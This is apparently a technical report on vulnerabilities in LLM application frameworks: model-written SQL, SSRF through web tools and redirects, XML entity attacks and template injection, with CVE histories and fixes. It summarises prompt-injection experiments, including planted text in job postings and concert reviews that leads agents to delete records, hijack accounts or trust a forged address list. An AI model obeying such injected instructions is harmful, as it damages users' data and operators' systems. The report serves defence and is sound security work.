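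The number of advisories partly reflects how closely people were looking. An automated agent from the security company Cantina found the Neo4j flaw, and SecureLayer7's tool found the one in MariaDB. Tools like these are well suited to finding a mistake that recurs in many similar pieces of code.

HeroDevs, which sells support for outdated software, warned in April that free fixes for Spring AI's 1.0 and 1.1 series would end after June 30. Both series have had at least one fix since. *Cross-User Information Disclosure and Cache Poisoning in Spring AI Redis Semantic Cache* (Torres, 2026) lists versions 1.0.11 and 1.1.10 among the fixes for CVE-2026-59417, which was disclosed on December 2. That flaw also exposes information to other users, but through a shared cache of answers.

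### When the model writes the query

LangChain's GraphCypherQAChain answers questions from a graph database, which stores records and the relationships between them. The model turns the question into a Cypher query, which LangChain runs. According to GitLab's *CVE-2024-8309* (2024), an attacker could use prompt injection to change records, copy sensitive data, reach other tenants' data, or stop the service by deleting all the data.

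The public databases differ on which versions are affected. GitLab lists langchain releases before 0.2.0 as affected and 0.2.0 as the fix. NVD's *CVE-2024-8309 Detail* lists version 0.2.5, which would be safe according to GitLab. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-115* (2024) also lists 0.2.5, but for langchain-community, a separate package, so the discrepancy may come from confusing the two packages.

The sources disagree even more about severity. NVD scores it 9.8, while huntr, which issued the CVE, gave it 4.9. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-8309* also gives 4.9 and rates the impact as low, because LangChain's documentation tells developers to restrict the database account by role and because an attack is possible only if the application accepts input from users. The first reason holds for operators who followed the documentation, but the second rules out few applications, since most chatbots take questions from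 users. Huntr and Red Hat also classify the attack as local rather than over a network, which does not fit a chatbot on a public website. For an exposed chatbot with a powerful database account, NVD's score seems more accurate.

GitLab's *CVE-2024-12909* (2025) describes an SQL injection flaw in LlamaIndex's FinanceChatLlamaPack, a ready-made component for financial questions. The flaw is in the function that the component's database agent uses to run queries. An attacker could then use PostgreSQL's large objects, a feature for storing big files, to execute code remotely. GitLab doesn't mention a language model, but the function belongs to an agent, so a model presumably supplies the query.

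The flaw affects versions up to 0.12.3 and has the maximum severity score of 10. The developers fixed it in a code branch called "stale_packages", but GitLab lists no fixed release. The branch's name suggests they were retiring the component, in which case anyone still using it should probably remove it.

### The prompt-to-SQL study

*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Castro and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of SQL injection through a language model. A 2025 conference version, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues), added tests of existing applications and revised the defences.

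The researchers built a small job marketplace with a chatbot that used LangChain's SQL chain. For each question, LangChain sends the model a prompt containing the question, a description of the tables and a form with fields for the query, its result and the answer. The model fills in the query and must stop there, or it would invent the result. LangChain runs the query, adds the real result to the form and sends everything back to the model, which fills in the answer. The chain runs one query per question, while LangChain's SQL agent can run several.

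The chatbot's database account could read every table and run any kind of SQL statement. The simulated attacker had only a web browser and did not know the source code or table names. But as Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian point out, such an outsider can act through the chatbot's account in plain language, without writing any SQL.

The researchers tried seven attacks on GPT-3.5 and repeated each one 20 times. With LangChain's standard prompt, the model wrote whatever query the attacker requested, so attempts to delete a table, change records or copy all users' details succeeded every time. The researchers then added instructions to the prompt prohibiting changes to the database and access to other users' data. Some simple attacks then failed, but reworded attacks got past both restrictions in every trial.

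The last two attacks were indirect. The attacker put instructions in the description of a job posting, and the chatbot read them while answering another user's question. One posting made the chatbot report that there were no jobs. This worked every time against the chain and in 60% of trials against the agent. The other posting made the agent replace a user's email address with the attacker's, which could let the attacker reset the user's password and take over the account. The agent then answered the original question as usual. This attack needed several queries, so it worked only on the agent.

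When the researchers repeated the attacks on six other models, none resisted reliably. Two were too error-prone to test fully. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 made the unauthorised change of address but left traces of it in the answer or got stuck repeating the change. GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the success rates are poor evidence about current models. The argument about prompts holds up better, because the researchers knew of no way to prove that a written instruction will hold against every input.

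The researchers also hired two security analysts to attack five open-source applications, with up to three hours for each. The analysts found a vulnerability in every one. The code of one application, dataherald, blocked changes to the database, so the analysts could only manipulate its answers. Na2SQL always ran exactly one query, which ruled out the multi-step attack. These limits in ordinary code worked where instructions to the model had not. The researchers also trained a language model to generate attack prompts automatically, and it succeeded in 11 of 23 scenarios.

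### Defences when there is no placeholder

Parameterised queries would have prevented many of the flaws in LlamaIndex and Spring AI, because in those cases a programmer wrote the command and an outsider supplied only part of it. When the model writes the entire query, there is no fixed command to protect. Pedro and colleagues rejected traditional tools for sanitising SQL because a harmful query from a model can be valid SQL with nothing to escape.

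Their first recommendation is to have a programmer write the query and let the model fill in only the values. In the cautious version of the shop's order lookup, for example, the model supplies only a surname. It can still supply the wrong customer's, so the application also has to check whose orders this user may see.

Some applications need free-form queries, and the researchers built four defences into LangChain for them. One checks the model's query before it runs and permits only commands that read data. This stopped all the attacks that changed the database and added an average of 0.7 milliseconds per query. Another rewrites the query so that it returns only data from rows the current user may read. If a user asks for everyone's email address, the rewritten query returns only their own. A third loads the user's own data into the prompt in advance, so that the model has less need to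 query the database, but this is practical only for small amounts of data.

The fourth defence is a second model that checks the query's results for hidden instructions before they reach the first model. The final version caught 99.55% of 1,120 malicious prompts, and an earlier test on 150 harmless results produced no false alarms. However, many of the malicious prompts were variations that a language model generated from the analysts' originals, and they were not designed to deceive this particular guard. The researchers accept that a targeted attack might get past it.

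The 2023 version of the study included restricted database permissions among its four defences. The later version replaced that defence with query checking because permissions are set in the database and a framework cannot supply them. The researchers still advise developers to give the model's account the lowest privileges it needs. They also recommend keeping sensitive information in separate tables or databases that the account cannot reach.

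For the shop, this could mean an account that can read orders and deliveries but cannot change them or access staff records or passwords. The database enforces these limits however the query was produced. They also cover cases that a query checker might miss, such as a command that appears only to read data but calls a dangerous function like those missing from Langroid's list.

However, table permissions cannot separate two customers whose orders are in the same table. A chatbot usually connects to the database through one account for all its users, so the database cannot distinguish between them. The application therefore has to limit which rows each user can access, for example by rewriting queries as in the study, and it has to take the user's identity from the login, never from the conversation. No permission setting would have stopped the job posting that made the chatbot deny there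 were any jobs, because the query that fetched it was legitimate and the chatbot needed access to job postings to do its work.

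## Requests to internal addresses: LangChain's web loaders and request tools

A tool that fetches web pages can reach any address that its server can reach, which normally includes internal addresses as well as the public internet. Restricting a database account's rights limits the damage a bad query can do, but a web-fetching tool usually has no account to restrict.

### Why a request from inside is dangerous

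Suppose the developers give the assistant at Miller's a tool that opens any web address. The model can then open the carrier's tracking page when a clerk asks about a late parcel, or look up the manufacturer's instructions when a customer asks which batteries a toy needs. The developers could not have listed all these sites in advance, and one general tool saves them from writing one for each site.

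According to the LangChain documentation page *RequestsToolkit*, this toolkit lets an agent send GET requests, which normally fetch data, and POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests, which normally create, change or remove it. The developer puts a description of a web service into the prompt, and the model uses it to choose which address to call.

The server that sends these requests often shares a private network with other machines, such as the one running the shop's stock system. Some internal services require no password because whoever set them up assumed that only trusted machines could connect. Others accept connections only through the loopback address, which means "this computer". Both kinds of service will accept a request from the assistant's tool, even if a stranger chose the address.

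Cloud servers can also reach another sensitive internal address, the metadata service, where they can look up their own settings and often get temporary credentials for the company's cloud account. If an outsider can make the tool request that address and can see the response, they may be able to use the account.

### The crawler that left its site

LangChain's RecursiveUrlLoader is a crawler that starts at one address and follows the links it finds, which is a quick way to load a whole website for RAG. Its `prevent_outside` option, on by default, is meant to keep it on the starting site. But GitLab's *CVE-2024-0243* (2024) reports that an attacker who controlled the site's contents could add a link to a different site, and the crawler would download that page too.

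GitLab does not explain the cause, but the loader probably compared the addresses as plain text, since the outside address in GitLab's example begins with all the characters of the permitted one. A comparison like that would treat `https://example.community` as part of `https://example.com`.

The flaw affects every release of the langchain package before 0.1.0, which fixed it. LangChain's current code splits each address into its parts and requires the host names to match exactly before it checks the rest. The attack does not need a language model, since ordinary code follows the links.

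Keeping a crawler to one site reduces the risk but does not remove it. In LangChain's example, Alice and Bob have sites on the same host, and a malicious link on Alice's site could still make the crawler send a request to Bob's. The rule also gives no protection if an outsider can choose the starting address. LangChain therefore advises operators to control who can submit addresses, and generally to keep crawlers off networks with internal servers.

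### Fixing a flaw with a warning

LangChain's WebResearchRetriever searches the web to research a question and loads the pages it finds. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1516* (2026) explains that nothing restricted the retriever to public internet addresses (CVE-2024-3095). An attacker could scan the server's ports, read responses from local services and sometimes obtain cloud metadata. They could also relay attacks on other people's websites through the server. The retriever could send only GET requests, but some internal services change data in response to them, and stolen credentials can be used elsewhere.

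Version 0.2.9 of langchain-community fixed the flaw by requiring developers to set a flag, `allow_dangerous_requests`, to true before using the retriever. The fix does not block any addresses. LangChain's *allow_dangerous_requests* describes the flag as a way to force users to acknowledge the risk. It suggests sending the requests through a proxy, a separate server that can refuse to forward requests to internal addresses.

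In the message that accompanies the fix, LangChain's *community[patch]: Force opt-in for WebResearchRetriever (CVE-2024-3095)*, the developers admit that their initial report of this flaw named the wrong package and the wrong code. GitLab's *CVE-2024-3095* (2024) lists langchain up to version 0.1.5 as affected and says that no solution is available. OSV's entry for the correct package, langchain-community, appeared only in July 2026. A scanner that relied on the older record could have flagged the wrong package and missed the vulnerable one.

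RequestsToolkit had the same weakness. GitLab's *CVE-2025-2828* (2025) reports that in langchain-community 0.0.27 the toolkit could reach local addresses, and lists every version before 0.0.28 as affected. The possible consequences are similar, but this toolkit can send requests that change or delete data.

GitLab published this entry in June 2025, but the code change it links to dates from March 2024, so anyone who had kept the package up to date had already had the fix for over a year. In *Add dangerous parameter to requests tool*, his note on that change, LangChain developer Yurtsev (2024) wrote that the documentation already described the tools as dangerous and that he was not sure an opt-in was necessary. With the change, each tool stops with an error unless the developer using it sets the opt-in flag. According to the error message, users could ask the server to contact an internal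 server.

This kind of fix is defensible because a library's developers cannot know which addresses an agent should be able to reach, and some companies want their agents to call internal services. The flag leaves the decision to someone who knows the network, and the risk is easy to overlook without a warning.

However, the tool doesn't work until a developer sets the flag, and it is then as unrestricted as before. LangChain's example for RequestsToolkit turns the flag on, so people who copy the example will probably do so too. The documentation still warns that end users can make arbitrary requests on behalf of the server. An operator who reads only "fixed in version 0.0.28" could easily believe that upgrading had removed the danger.

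### The JavaScript loader and its redirects

LangChain's JavaScript edition has its own RecursiveUrlLoader, in the package @langchain/community. In February 2026, two years after the Python advisory, GitLab's *CVE-2026-26019* (2026) reported that this loader could also leave its permitted site. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-26019*, an entry in Docker's vulnerability database, confirms that the loader only tested whether a link's address began with the text of the permitted address. The loader also did not check for private addresses or metadata services. An attacker needed some influence over a page that the crawler visited, and a link in a forum post could be enough.

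Version 1.1.14 made the loader compare origins, so the protocol, host name and port of the two addresses must all match. It also added a validation function that runs before each request and rejects private and loopback addresses, known metadata services and any protocol other than HTTP or HTTPS. Developers cannot turn off the block on metadata services.

Two weeks later, GitLab's *CVE-2026-27795* (2026) reported a way to bypass these protections with redirects. A web server can answer a request with a new address, which JavaScript's `fetch` function follows automatically. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-27795* explains that the loader had validated only the first address, so a public page could pass the check and then redirect the crawler to an internal service. The `preventOutside` option did not stop this.

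The February 11 fix compared addresses properly and had a sensible list of forbidden destinations, but it applied these checks before the final destination was known. The follow-up, version 1.1.18, therefore turns off automatic redirects. When a server redirects the loader to a new address, the loader validates that address in the same way as the first before continuing, up to a maximum number of redirects.

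NVD's *CVE-2026-27795 Detail* describes the flaw as present "prior to version 1.1.8", which is almost certainly a typing error, since the same record says that the flaw bypasses protections introduced in 1.1.14 and recommends upgrading to 1.1.18. An operator who took 1.1.8 literally would wrongly think 1.1.14 was safe.

### The same gap in Python, and a smaller one

Seven weeks after the JavaScript fix, LangChain disclosed the same mistake in Python. Its HTMLHeaderTextSplitter has a function that fetches a web page before splitting it. According to OSV's *GHSA-fv5p-p927-qmxr* (2026), this function validated the address it received but then followed redirects without checking them. The flaw affects langchain-text-splitters before version 1.1.2.

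According to OSV, an attacker could make the server send a request to an internal address, but could read the result only if the application showed them the document's contents. The metadata services of Google and Microsoft, and the newer version of Amazon's, were not exposed because they require a special header that the attacker could not add to the request. Amazon's older version does not require the header, so it was exposed.

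The langchain-openai package, which connects LangChain to OpenAI's models, had a related flaw. To estimate how many tokens a message will use, it downloads any pictures in the message to get their dimensions. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2562* reports that it originally downloaded them from any address. Version 1.1.9 added a check for internal addresses, a 50-megabyte size limit, an explicit time limit and an option to turn off downloads.

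That check also had a gap, described in GitLab's *CVE-2026-41488* (2026). Before a program can contact a website, it has to look up the numerical address for the site's name. The package looked up the name once to check it and again to download the picture. The owner of a domain controls the answers to these lookups, and could give a public address for the check and an internal one for the download. This technique is called DNS rebinding.

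The practical danger was small. langchain-openai reads only the image's dimensions and never returns the downloaded data, so an attacker could at most infer from delays or errors whether an internal service was running. Version 1.1.14 fixed the flaw.

The fix to the text splitter handles both redirects and rebinding. The new code looks up the hostname, checks the IP address and connects to that same address, repeating these steps for every redirect. LangChain's developers also deprecated the splitter's fetching function and now advise users to download pages themselves and pass in the text. Users who do this with an ordinary download function will lose the new protection unless they add similar checks.

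### Spring AI and LiteLLM

Spring AI had a flaw much like the one in langchain-openai. Its BedrockProxyChatModel component sends messages to models on Amazon's Bedrock service, and a message can include the address of a picture or other media. Spring's *CVE-2026-22742* (2026) reports that the component did not validate these addresses sufficiently, so a user could make the server send requests to unintended internal or external destinations. The flaw affects the 1.0 and 1.1 series, and versions 1.0.5 and 1.1.4 fixed it. In both frameworks, the attacker supplies the address directly and does not have to manipulate a model.

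The main danger in the LiteLLM gateway was that a user could steal the operator's OpenAI API key. GitLab's *CVE-2024-6587* (2024) explains that a user could choose where the gateway sent a chat request. The request included the key, so a malicious user could direct it to their own server, read the key and use the operator's account. GitLab lists version 1.38.10 as vulnerable, and Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2024-6587 litellm* lists every version below 1.44.8.

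A filter for private addresses would not have prevented this, because the attacker's server can have a public address. A gateway instead needs a list of permitted destinations, which should be practical for LiteLLM because an operator normally uses only a few model providers.

The LiteLLM flaw also seems much more likely to attract attackers. Fluid Attacks gives it an EPSS estimate of about 80%, while Docker Scout lists estimates below 0.1% for both JavaScript loader flaws. One likely reason is that the attack on LiteLLM directly gives the attacker a usable key. An attack on the crawler succeeds only if the victim has something valuable on the internal network and crawls a page that the attacker can influence.

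### The TicketOracle experiment

The crawlers follow an outsider's link through ordinary code. With RequestsToolkit, the model chooses the address, so an attacker has to influence the model first. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian measured how often this works in an SSRF experiment published in August 2026. Their paper also classifies model-mediated web attacks.

They name eight classes of attack, each after the flaw it finally exploits. Besides SQL and template injection, they found documented cases of three more. In command injection, the model adds an attacker's text to an operating-system command. In cross-site scripting, it writes a script that runs in a user's browser. In an insecure direct object reference, an application looks up a record by its number without checking who is asking. When a user asked one chatbot about other customers' order numbers, it gave out those customers' email and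 delivery addresses.

The other three classes are SSRF, XXE and cross-site request forgery. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious web page makes a signed-in user's browser send a request. In the researchers' scenario, that request stores false information in an AI assistant's memory. This class differs from the others because the attacker does not have to influence the model at the start. The harm comes later, perhaps in another session, when the model reads the false memory and relies on it. The classification leaves out features that run model-written code, such as LangChain's LLMMathChain.

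For the SSRF experiment, the researchers built TicketOracle, a small concert website with a chatbot whose only tool sends a GET request to any address the model supplies. An administration service with users' personal details runs on the same computer and accepts only loopback connections, so the tool can reach it even though an outsider cannot. The researchers deliberately left out address checks and assumed that an attacker could guess conventional internal addresses.

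The researchers tested five scenarios in April 2026, running ten trials of each on seven models. In four, the attacker writes to the chatbot and tries to make it test whether a port is open, retrieve users' details, delete a record, or send a "blind" request, which changes something but returns an empty response. The fifth, the stored attack, is an indirect prompt injection hidden in a concert review.

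The researchers also compared two system prompts, an ordinary one and a hardened one that listed the permitted addresses and events and told the model to refuse anything else. The table shows how many of the ten attacks succeeded. The four direct attacks in the table used the ordinary prompt.

| Model | Open port | Users' details | Deletion | Blind request | Stored, ordinary prompt | Stored, hardened prompt |
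|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model's resistance to one request was a poor guide to its resistance to another, so a developer who tested only one kind of attack could badly misjudge a model. GPT-oss never disclosed users' details but carried out the deletion every time. Nearly all the direct attacks succeeded against Qwen and DeepSeek, but neither model ever followed the instructions in the review.

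The hardened prompt stopped every direct attack on every model. Two models had been vulnerable to the stored attack, and the prompt reduced successful attacks on GPT-oss from five to none but raised them on Llama from six to ten. The hidden text in the review falsely claimed that the list of permitted addresses had changed, and Llama apparently treated this as true. The list existed only as text in the prompt, so the model had to apply it, and false text could mislead it. If the tool's code had enforced the list, the false claim would have had no effect.

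The numbers are rough. All ten trials of a scenario took place in one conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers. Claude's refusals, for example, shrank from long explanations to almost a single word. Even if the trials had been independent, ten failures would be consistent with a true success rate of about one in four. The researchers also did not refine their prompts against the models that refused, as a determined attacker would.

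The scoring may understate the danger because, except in the blind scenario, a trial counted as a success only if the model also reported the result to the user. If the model had deleted a record without mentioning it, the researchers would have counted the trial as a failure. Several developers have released newer models since April, so the individual scores are already dated.

### Checks outside the model

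Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian consider checks in the application's own code the most important protection, and they prefer a design in which the model never supplies an address. In TicketOracle, the model would name an event, and the application would build the address from a validated event number. For Miller's, the model could supply a parcel number for the application to add to the carrier's usual tracking address. A fixed database query in which the model fills in only the surname works the same way.

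Ready-made checks may not cover these attacks. The researchers looked at Guardrails AI, a library of validators for model inputs and outputs, and found that most of the validators did not apply to their scenarios. The exception was one for SQL.

If a tool has to read the open web, the application must parse each URL properly, check the IP address that the hostname resolves to, and repeat the check for every redirect, everywhere it sends requests. LangChain's text splitter was vulnerable even though the framework already had a validation function, because the splitter applied it only to the first URL and not to redirects.

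One way to avoid such omissions is to put the rules in the library that sends the requests. A package from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, modifies Python's widely used requests library so that developers can block dangerous destinations and permit safe ones. It would not cover code that sends requests some other way, such as LangChain's image downloads, which used a different library called httpx. The crawling library Crawlee builds some of its protection into its own HTTP clients, all of which reject protocols other than HTTP and HTTPS, according to its *Security of web scraping*.

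Operators can also use firewall rules to limit where a server may open outbound connections. Most firewalls are set up mainly to block unwanted incoming connections, and may let the server connect to almost anything. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend blocking outbound connections by default and allowing only the destinations the server needs. GCVE's *GHSA-2g6r-c272-w58r* suggests outbound filtering for operators who cannot yet upgrade langchain-openai, and Docker Scout suggests running the JavaScript crawler where it cannot reach internal services.

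These rules apply to the connection itself, so a misleading address, a redirect or a changed lookup does not get around them. They are harder to apply to an assistant that must read arbitrary websites, but an operator can still block private addresses and metadata services while leaving the public web open. Blocking those would not stop a program from sending a secret to an attacker's public server, as LiteLLM did.

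A firewall elsewhere on the network would not have protected TicketOracle either, because a loopback request never leaves the computer. The operator would have to run the fetching tool on a separate machine or in an isolated container with its own loopback address, and block it from reaching the administration service. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also recommend that such services require a login even for internal requests, so that an outsider who got a request through would still need a password.

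## XML files that read other files: LangChain's Evernote loader and HTML splitter

An XML external entity (XXE) flaw lets an XML file make the server's parser send a request to an internal address, even if the application has no tool for fetching web pages. More often, the parser opens a file on the server's disk.

### What an entity is

XML marks up text with tags, much as HTML does. An author can also define abbreviations called entities in the document type definition (DTD), a block at the top of the document. If Miller's kept its returns policy in XML, the author could define `shop` as "Miller's, 12 Market Street" and write `&shop;` wherever the address belonged. The parser would replace each `&shop;` with the full text, so if the shop moved, it would only have to change one line.

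An external entity gives the address of some text instead of the text itself. This is useful in publishing, because a long manual can keep its chapters in separate files and a dozen documents can share one legal notice. XML inherited entities from an older markup language, SGML, according to the Python developer Heimes in *It's just XML, what could probably go wrong?* He thinks most developers don't know that a DTD can make a parser load a file or send a web request. The problem has lasted so long partly because a parser that does this is following the XML standard.

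The parser runs with the application's permissions, so it can open any file that the application can, including configuration files that contain passwords. But Heimes notes that the text an entity brings in has to be valid XML, so some files will cause an error instead of leaking. Some parsers block web addresses but still open local files.

Entities can exhaust a server's memory without reading other files. One entity can contain others, so a file of a few hundred bytes can expand to several gigabytes. Many parsers therefore limit the size and depth of the documents they build.

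### The Evernote loader

LangChain's EverNoteLoader reads the .enex files that the note-taking app Evernote exports. It extracts the text of each note and by default joins the notes into one document, which can then be split and indexed.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-6984* (2025) reports that LangChain's Evernote loader called `iterparse`, a function of the Python library lxml, without turning off external entities. An attacker who could get a crafted notes file into the loader could read local files. The flaw affects every version of langchain-community before 0.3.27, which fixed it. Its severity score of 7.5 reflects only a loss of confidentiality. The score is also based on the attacker needing no account, which is true only where an application accepts notes from strangers. A company that imports only its own staff's notebooks faces much less risk.

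The old code shows that LangChain's developers had thought about entities, but only as a source of parsing errors. Some notes contain an entity for a non-breaking space that XML does not define, which made the parser stop with an error, so the developers set it to continue after errors. They also switched on `huge_tree` because the parser might otherwise raise an error on very long text. lxml's *Class iterparse* describes this option as disabling security restrictions.

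In the repaired version, LangChain turned off entities and reversed both choices. It also explicitly blocks network access, but lxml already did that by default, so the old loader mainly put local files at risk. Because Evernote stores attachments as text inside the export file, the stricter settings could make the new loader reject a notebook with a very large attachment that the old one would have accepted.

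Published records give different version numbers for the flaw. Debian's *CVE-2025-6984* repeats the original description, which lists 0.3.63 as the affected version. That number does not fit langchain-community, where the flaw was fixed in 0.3.27, and may belong to another LangChain package. An operator who compared the two numbers could wrongly conclude that 0.3.27 was still vulnerable.

Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6984* lists no workaround that meets the company's standards, so the remaining option is to upgrade. The flaw also affected software that people wouldn't think of as a chatbot. Red Hat had to issue a fix for its Ansible Automation Platform, which is used to manage servers.

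### A safer default that missed one function

lxml's maintainers had dealt with external entities well before this advisory. In version 5.0.0, lxml (2023) stopped expanding them by default, to prevent documents from loading arbitrary files and URLs. The new default still expands abbreviations whose text is in the document itself, so the returns policy at Miller's would work as before.

However, lxml's maintainers did not change the default for `iterparse`, which EverNoteLoader used. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41066* (2026) reported in April that `iterparse` and one other parser still let untrusted XML read local files. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-41066*, lxml 6.1.0 made the safe setting the default for every parser.

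Neither record mentions LangChain. But an operator who upgraded lxml to 5.0 and kept an old version of langchain-community was presumably still exposed, even though the release notes seemed to indicate that the problem was fixed.

### The HTML splitter and its stylesheets

HTMLSectionSplitter cuts a web page into sections at its headings. Some pages use larger type instead of heading tags, so the splitter first converts certain tags into headings with an XSLT stylesheet, a program that turns one XML document into another.

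LangChain supplies a stylesheet, but the class also used to accept the path to a different one. According to LangChain's old documentation, this was for pages with other formats and layouts. LangChain's *text splitters* (2024) records that the option did not work until June 2024, when a contributor fixed two small bugs in how the class handled the path.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-6985* (2025) reports that the class ran any stylesheet it received, without restrictions. An attacker could read whatever the LangChain process could reach, including SSH keys (used to log in to other servers), source code and cloud metadata. The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 and affects every version of langchain-text-splitters before 0.3.9.

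How the attack works depends on the version of lxml. A stylesheet is an XML document, so it can define external entities, and lxml up to 4.9 resolved them while parsing it. Version 5.0 blocked this. But XSLT's `document()` function also reads other documents while the stylesheet is running, for example to look up exchange rates for a price list in a separate file.

Turning off entities has no effect on `document()`, because the parser handles entities while reading the stylesheet, and `document()` runs afterwards, when the stylesheet is executed. lxml's *Document loading and URL resolving* shows that a stylesheet loads such documents independently of the file it is transforming, so a harmless web page doesn't help either.

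lxml has a separate control for this, and lxml's *Class XSLTAccessControl* shows that it allows all file and network access unless the developer restricts it. The control is not new, either. Veillard (2002), in *Beginning for a security framework for libxslt*, announced the first version for libxslt, the library that lxml uses to run stylesheets. He was worried that stylesheets could reach files and other resources "all around without much control".

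With lxml 5.0 or later, this flaw resembles running untrusted code more than it resembles XXE, although it still has the CWE number for XXE. Heimes says that XSLT is a full programming language and advises never running a stylesheet from an untrusted source. Microsoft's *XSLT Security Considerations* similarly recommends enabling `document()` only for trusted stylesheets.

NVD's *CVE-2025-6985 Detail* describes the HTML splitter flaw as exploitable in "default deployments that enable custom XSLT", which is confusing because the default was LangChain's own stylesheet. According to the published account, an attacker has to supply the stylesheet, and a malicious web page is not enough. Few applications are likely to let outsiders supply one. The Evernote flaw needed only a malicious data file, so it was probably more serious in practice, even though the two flaws have equal scores.

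In version 0.3.9, LangChain removed the option, so the splitter now runs only the stylesheet that comes with the package. It also turned off entities in the parser that reads the stylesheet and used lxml's access control to deny it all file and network access. Removing the option was enough to stop the published attack, but the other changes would still help if custom stylesheets were brought back. Upgrading to 0.3.9 is no longer enough, because the redirect flaw in HTMLHeaderTextSplitter, which is in the same package, wasn't fixed until 1.1.2.

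### Why retrieval toolkits are exposed

A web application that accepts one XML format has one parser to configure, but retrieval toolkits offer loaders for dozens of formats, and each loader starts with the default settings of the parser its author chose. The old Evernote loader credits a code snippet posted online, and such snippets usually show the shortest code that works on a harmless file.

The parser is often installed separately. According to LangChain's instructions, users of the Evernote loader must install lxml themselves. Two servers with the same version of LangChain can therefore have different versions of lxml with different weaknesses, and a scanner that checks only LangChain will not detect the difference.

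Retrieval also gives an attacker a way to read the stolen text. A RAG application indexes what it parses so that it can repeat it later. Many other programs never display the contents of an uploaded file, so an attacker may learn little even if the parser opens a secret file. If a supplier sent Miller's a malicious notes file, the loader could store the assistant's configuration file among the product notes. The supplier, or a clerk with an innocent question, might then see a password in an answer. The language model isn't involved until it produces that answer, so screening prompts for suspicious instructions would not prevent the attack.

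Upgrading the loader does not remove text that an earlier version already copied into the vector store. An operator who accepted notes files from outsiders should probably delete those documents and import them again, and change any passwords that the old loader could have read.

### Apache Tika and the XML inside a PDF

Apache Tika is a Java toolkit that extracts text from many file types. SecurityWeek calls its role in search engines, content management systems and data analysis tools essential. Haystack and Spring AI have components that use it to read documents.

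Allison (2025), in *CVE-2025-66516*, announced a critical XXE flaw in Tika that an attacker can exploit with a PDF. A PDF can contain an XFA form, which is XML, and Tika parsed it unsafely. A developer who accepts only PDFs might reasonably overlook the risk of XML attacks.

Tika's maintainers had already disclosed the flaw before December 2025, in an August notice numbered CVE-2025-54988, but that notice named only the PDF module. Allison, who helps maintain Tika, explains that the PDF module was only the entry point. The faulty code and its fix were in the core module, so anyone who had followed the August notice and upgraded only the PDF module was still vulnerable. The notice also omitted the 1.x series, where the PDF parser is in a different module, tika-parsers.

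The affected versions in the corrected notice are tika-core from 1.13 to 3.2.1, the PDF module from 2.0.0 to 3.2.1, and tika-parsers from 1.13 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. The fix is in tika-core 3.2.2, so users of the 1.x series apparently have to move up two major versions to get it.

SecurityWeek scores the severity of this one mistake at 8.4 under the August identifier and 10 under the December one, while OSV's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025) gives the latter 9.8. OSV's score is based on the assumption that an attacker could alter data and stop the service as well as steal secrets, whereas the scores for LangChain's two flaws cover only the loss of secrets, so some of the gap between Tika and LangChain comes from the scorers' assumptions. CISA's assessment, in MITRE's *Apache Tika core, Apache Tika parsers, Apache Tika PDF parser module* (2025), records a proof of concept but no attacks.

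### Few cases, and one hypothetical

XXE flaws in agent frameworks seem to be rare. The two in LangChain are the clearest documented examples, though there may well be others. One reason is that Python's own XML parsers are fairly safe. According to Heimes, they have not loaded external entities from files or the network since Python 3.6.8 and 3.7.1, so a loader is mostly at risk if its author chose lxml or another outside library. The count also leaves out flaws recorded under other projects, such as the one in Tika, even if a framework passes files to them.

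No published incident involves XML that a model wrote. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an XXE attack of this kind, but it is a hypothetical scenario that they did not test. In it, a chatbot helps office staff use an old system by turning their requests into XML. An attacker gets the model to include an external entity, and the old system's parser resolves it.

The scenario is plausible because many companies still exchange XML between systems, but the same parser setting would fix the problem whether a person or a model wrote the file.

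### Safer settings

Heimes recommends refusing DTDs where possible, and otherwise not expanding entities or fetching anything from outside the document. He also advises limiting input size and parsing time. His defusedxml package wraps Python's standard parsers and by default raises an error if a document defines any entities. For lxml, developers can set `resolve_entities` to false, as LangChain did. Some Java parsers have a setting that rejects any document with a DTD.

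Stopping with an error is probably better for a program that imports strangers' files. A document that tries to define an external entity is unusual enough to investigate, and a parser that silently skips the entity hides the attempt. Refusing every DTD is harder for a loader whose format normally includes one.

None of this helps with a parser nobody knew was there, such as the one that reads forms inside PDFs. An operator can limit the damage by running all document parsing in a separate process that has no access to passwords, keys or internal services. An XML entity can still make the parser open files, but only those the process has permission to read.

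## Prompt templates that run as code: LangChain, Haystack, LiteLLM and RAGFlow

LangChain stopped its HTML splitter from accepting other people's stylesheets because a stylesheet is a program. A prompt template can also be a program, even when it looks like ordinary text with blanks to fill in. Server-side template injection (SSTI) lets an outsider write part of that program.

### Filling in a greeting and writing one

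Suppose the company that built the assistant for Miller's opens every conversation with this Jinja2 template:

```
Hello, {{ name }}. How can we help?
```

Jinja2 replaces the part in double braces with the customer's name, so Ms O'Reilly sees "Hello, Ms O'Reilly. How can we help?" Her apostrophe does no harm here. Even if she typed double braces into the name field, they would appear as ordinary characters, because Jinja2 only runs instructions in the template, not in the values it inserts. The template and the name stay separate, like the command and the value in a parameterised query.

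Now suppose that other shops want their own greetings, and the company adds a settings page where each shop can write one. A florist enters this:

```
Good {% if hour < 12 %}morning{% else %}afternoon{% endif %}, {{ name }}.
```

The florist's greeting is a short program that the florist wrote and the company's server runs. This one is harmless, and Jinja2 is designed for tasks like choosing between "morning" and "afternoon", but the settings page would also accept a malicious template.

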